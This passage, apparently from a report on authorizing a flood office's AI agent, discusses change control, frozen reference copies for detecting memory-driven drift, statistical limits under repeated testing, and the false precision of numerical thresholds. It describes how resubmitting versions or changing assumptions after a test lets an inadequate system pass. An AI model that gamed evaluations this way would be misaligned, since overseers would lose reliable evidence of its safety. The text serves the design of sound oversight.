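Retesting after every small edit would be expensive. Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing the change control plan used for medical devices, in which the authority approves a limited range of changes in advance. For example, the flood office could allow updates to depot telephone numbers but not to the instructions for using them.

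Richard and colleagues describe using a frozen reference copy to detect changes caused by an agent's growing memory. The copy preserves the model, settings and starting memory of the authorized system. Each month, the flood office could give the working system and the copy the same 100 recent situations. Suppose the two disagree on 20 proposals, while two runs of the copy disagree on 8. The extra disagreement probably comes from the working system's memory. The working system's proposals may be better, so officers have to read the ones that differ before deciding what to do.

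The copy has an advantage over monitoring software that keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour, because a slow decline can gradually become part of that baseline. But a copy is hard to keep if the model runs on a developer's computers, so the office would need a contract that keeps the old version available. Nobody has yet established how large a difference should trigger a new test, which Richard and colleagues call the main unresolved question.

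Retesting makes it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by chance. A system with a true critical error rate of 5% has just under a 5% chance of completing 59 independent cases without a critical error. If developers submit ten versions that are no better, each tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Reusing the cases would raise that chance further, because the developers could learn from each failure.

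Chatrath and colleagues therefore forbid using the held-out cases to adjust a rule that has failed on them, and any changed rule needs new cases. The flood office should also log every official attempt and show them all to the authorizing official. It could set a maximum number of attempts and divide the 5% equally among them. With five attempts, each would have to meet a 99% confidence limit, which takes 90 independent cases without a critical error instead of 59.

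Repeated checks of one unchanged system raise a related problem, because an ordinary confidence limit is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a limit on the chance of meeting a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and this limit stays valid however often someone checks. On records of coding agents' sessions, it was tighter than a standard limit corrected for repeated checks. That result depends on how the researchers sorted failures into kinds, and they used an AI model to identify the failures. The method would suit the flood office's monitoring in service, but it doesn't justify letting developers submit new versions until one passes.

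### Do numerical thresholds give false precision?

The flood office's figures arguably look more exact than they are. The 5% limit depends on an estimate that one wrong hold in five goes unnoticed, and the 5.8% depends on an assumed correlation of 0.2. With a correlation of 0.15, the same clean test would have given 4.7%, and the agent would have been allowed to place holds. It seems odd to base the authorization on such a small difference when both numbers are so uncertain.

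But without a threshold, the official would still have to decide whether 240 clean cases are enough. That decision involves the same judgments about harm, exposure and correlation, and nobody else could examine them or tell whether they changed after the results came in. El Filali and Bedar therefore want organizations to keep thresholds and grading rules as audit evidence. Without such records, they argue, accountability turns into "informal judgment and retrospective justification".

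The reply is convincing only if the office publishes its assumptions with the threshold and shows how the result would change under other reasonable assumptions. The official should also be free to depart from the rule by giving a reason in writing. If an official grants the power to place holds at 5.8% and writes that the flood season is a week away, others can dispute the decision. If the official instead changes the correlation to 0.15 after the test, the agent gets the same power, but the report shows an ordinary pass.
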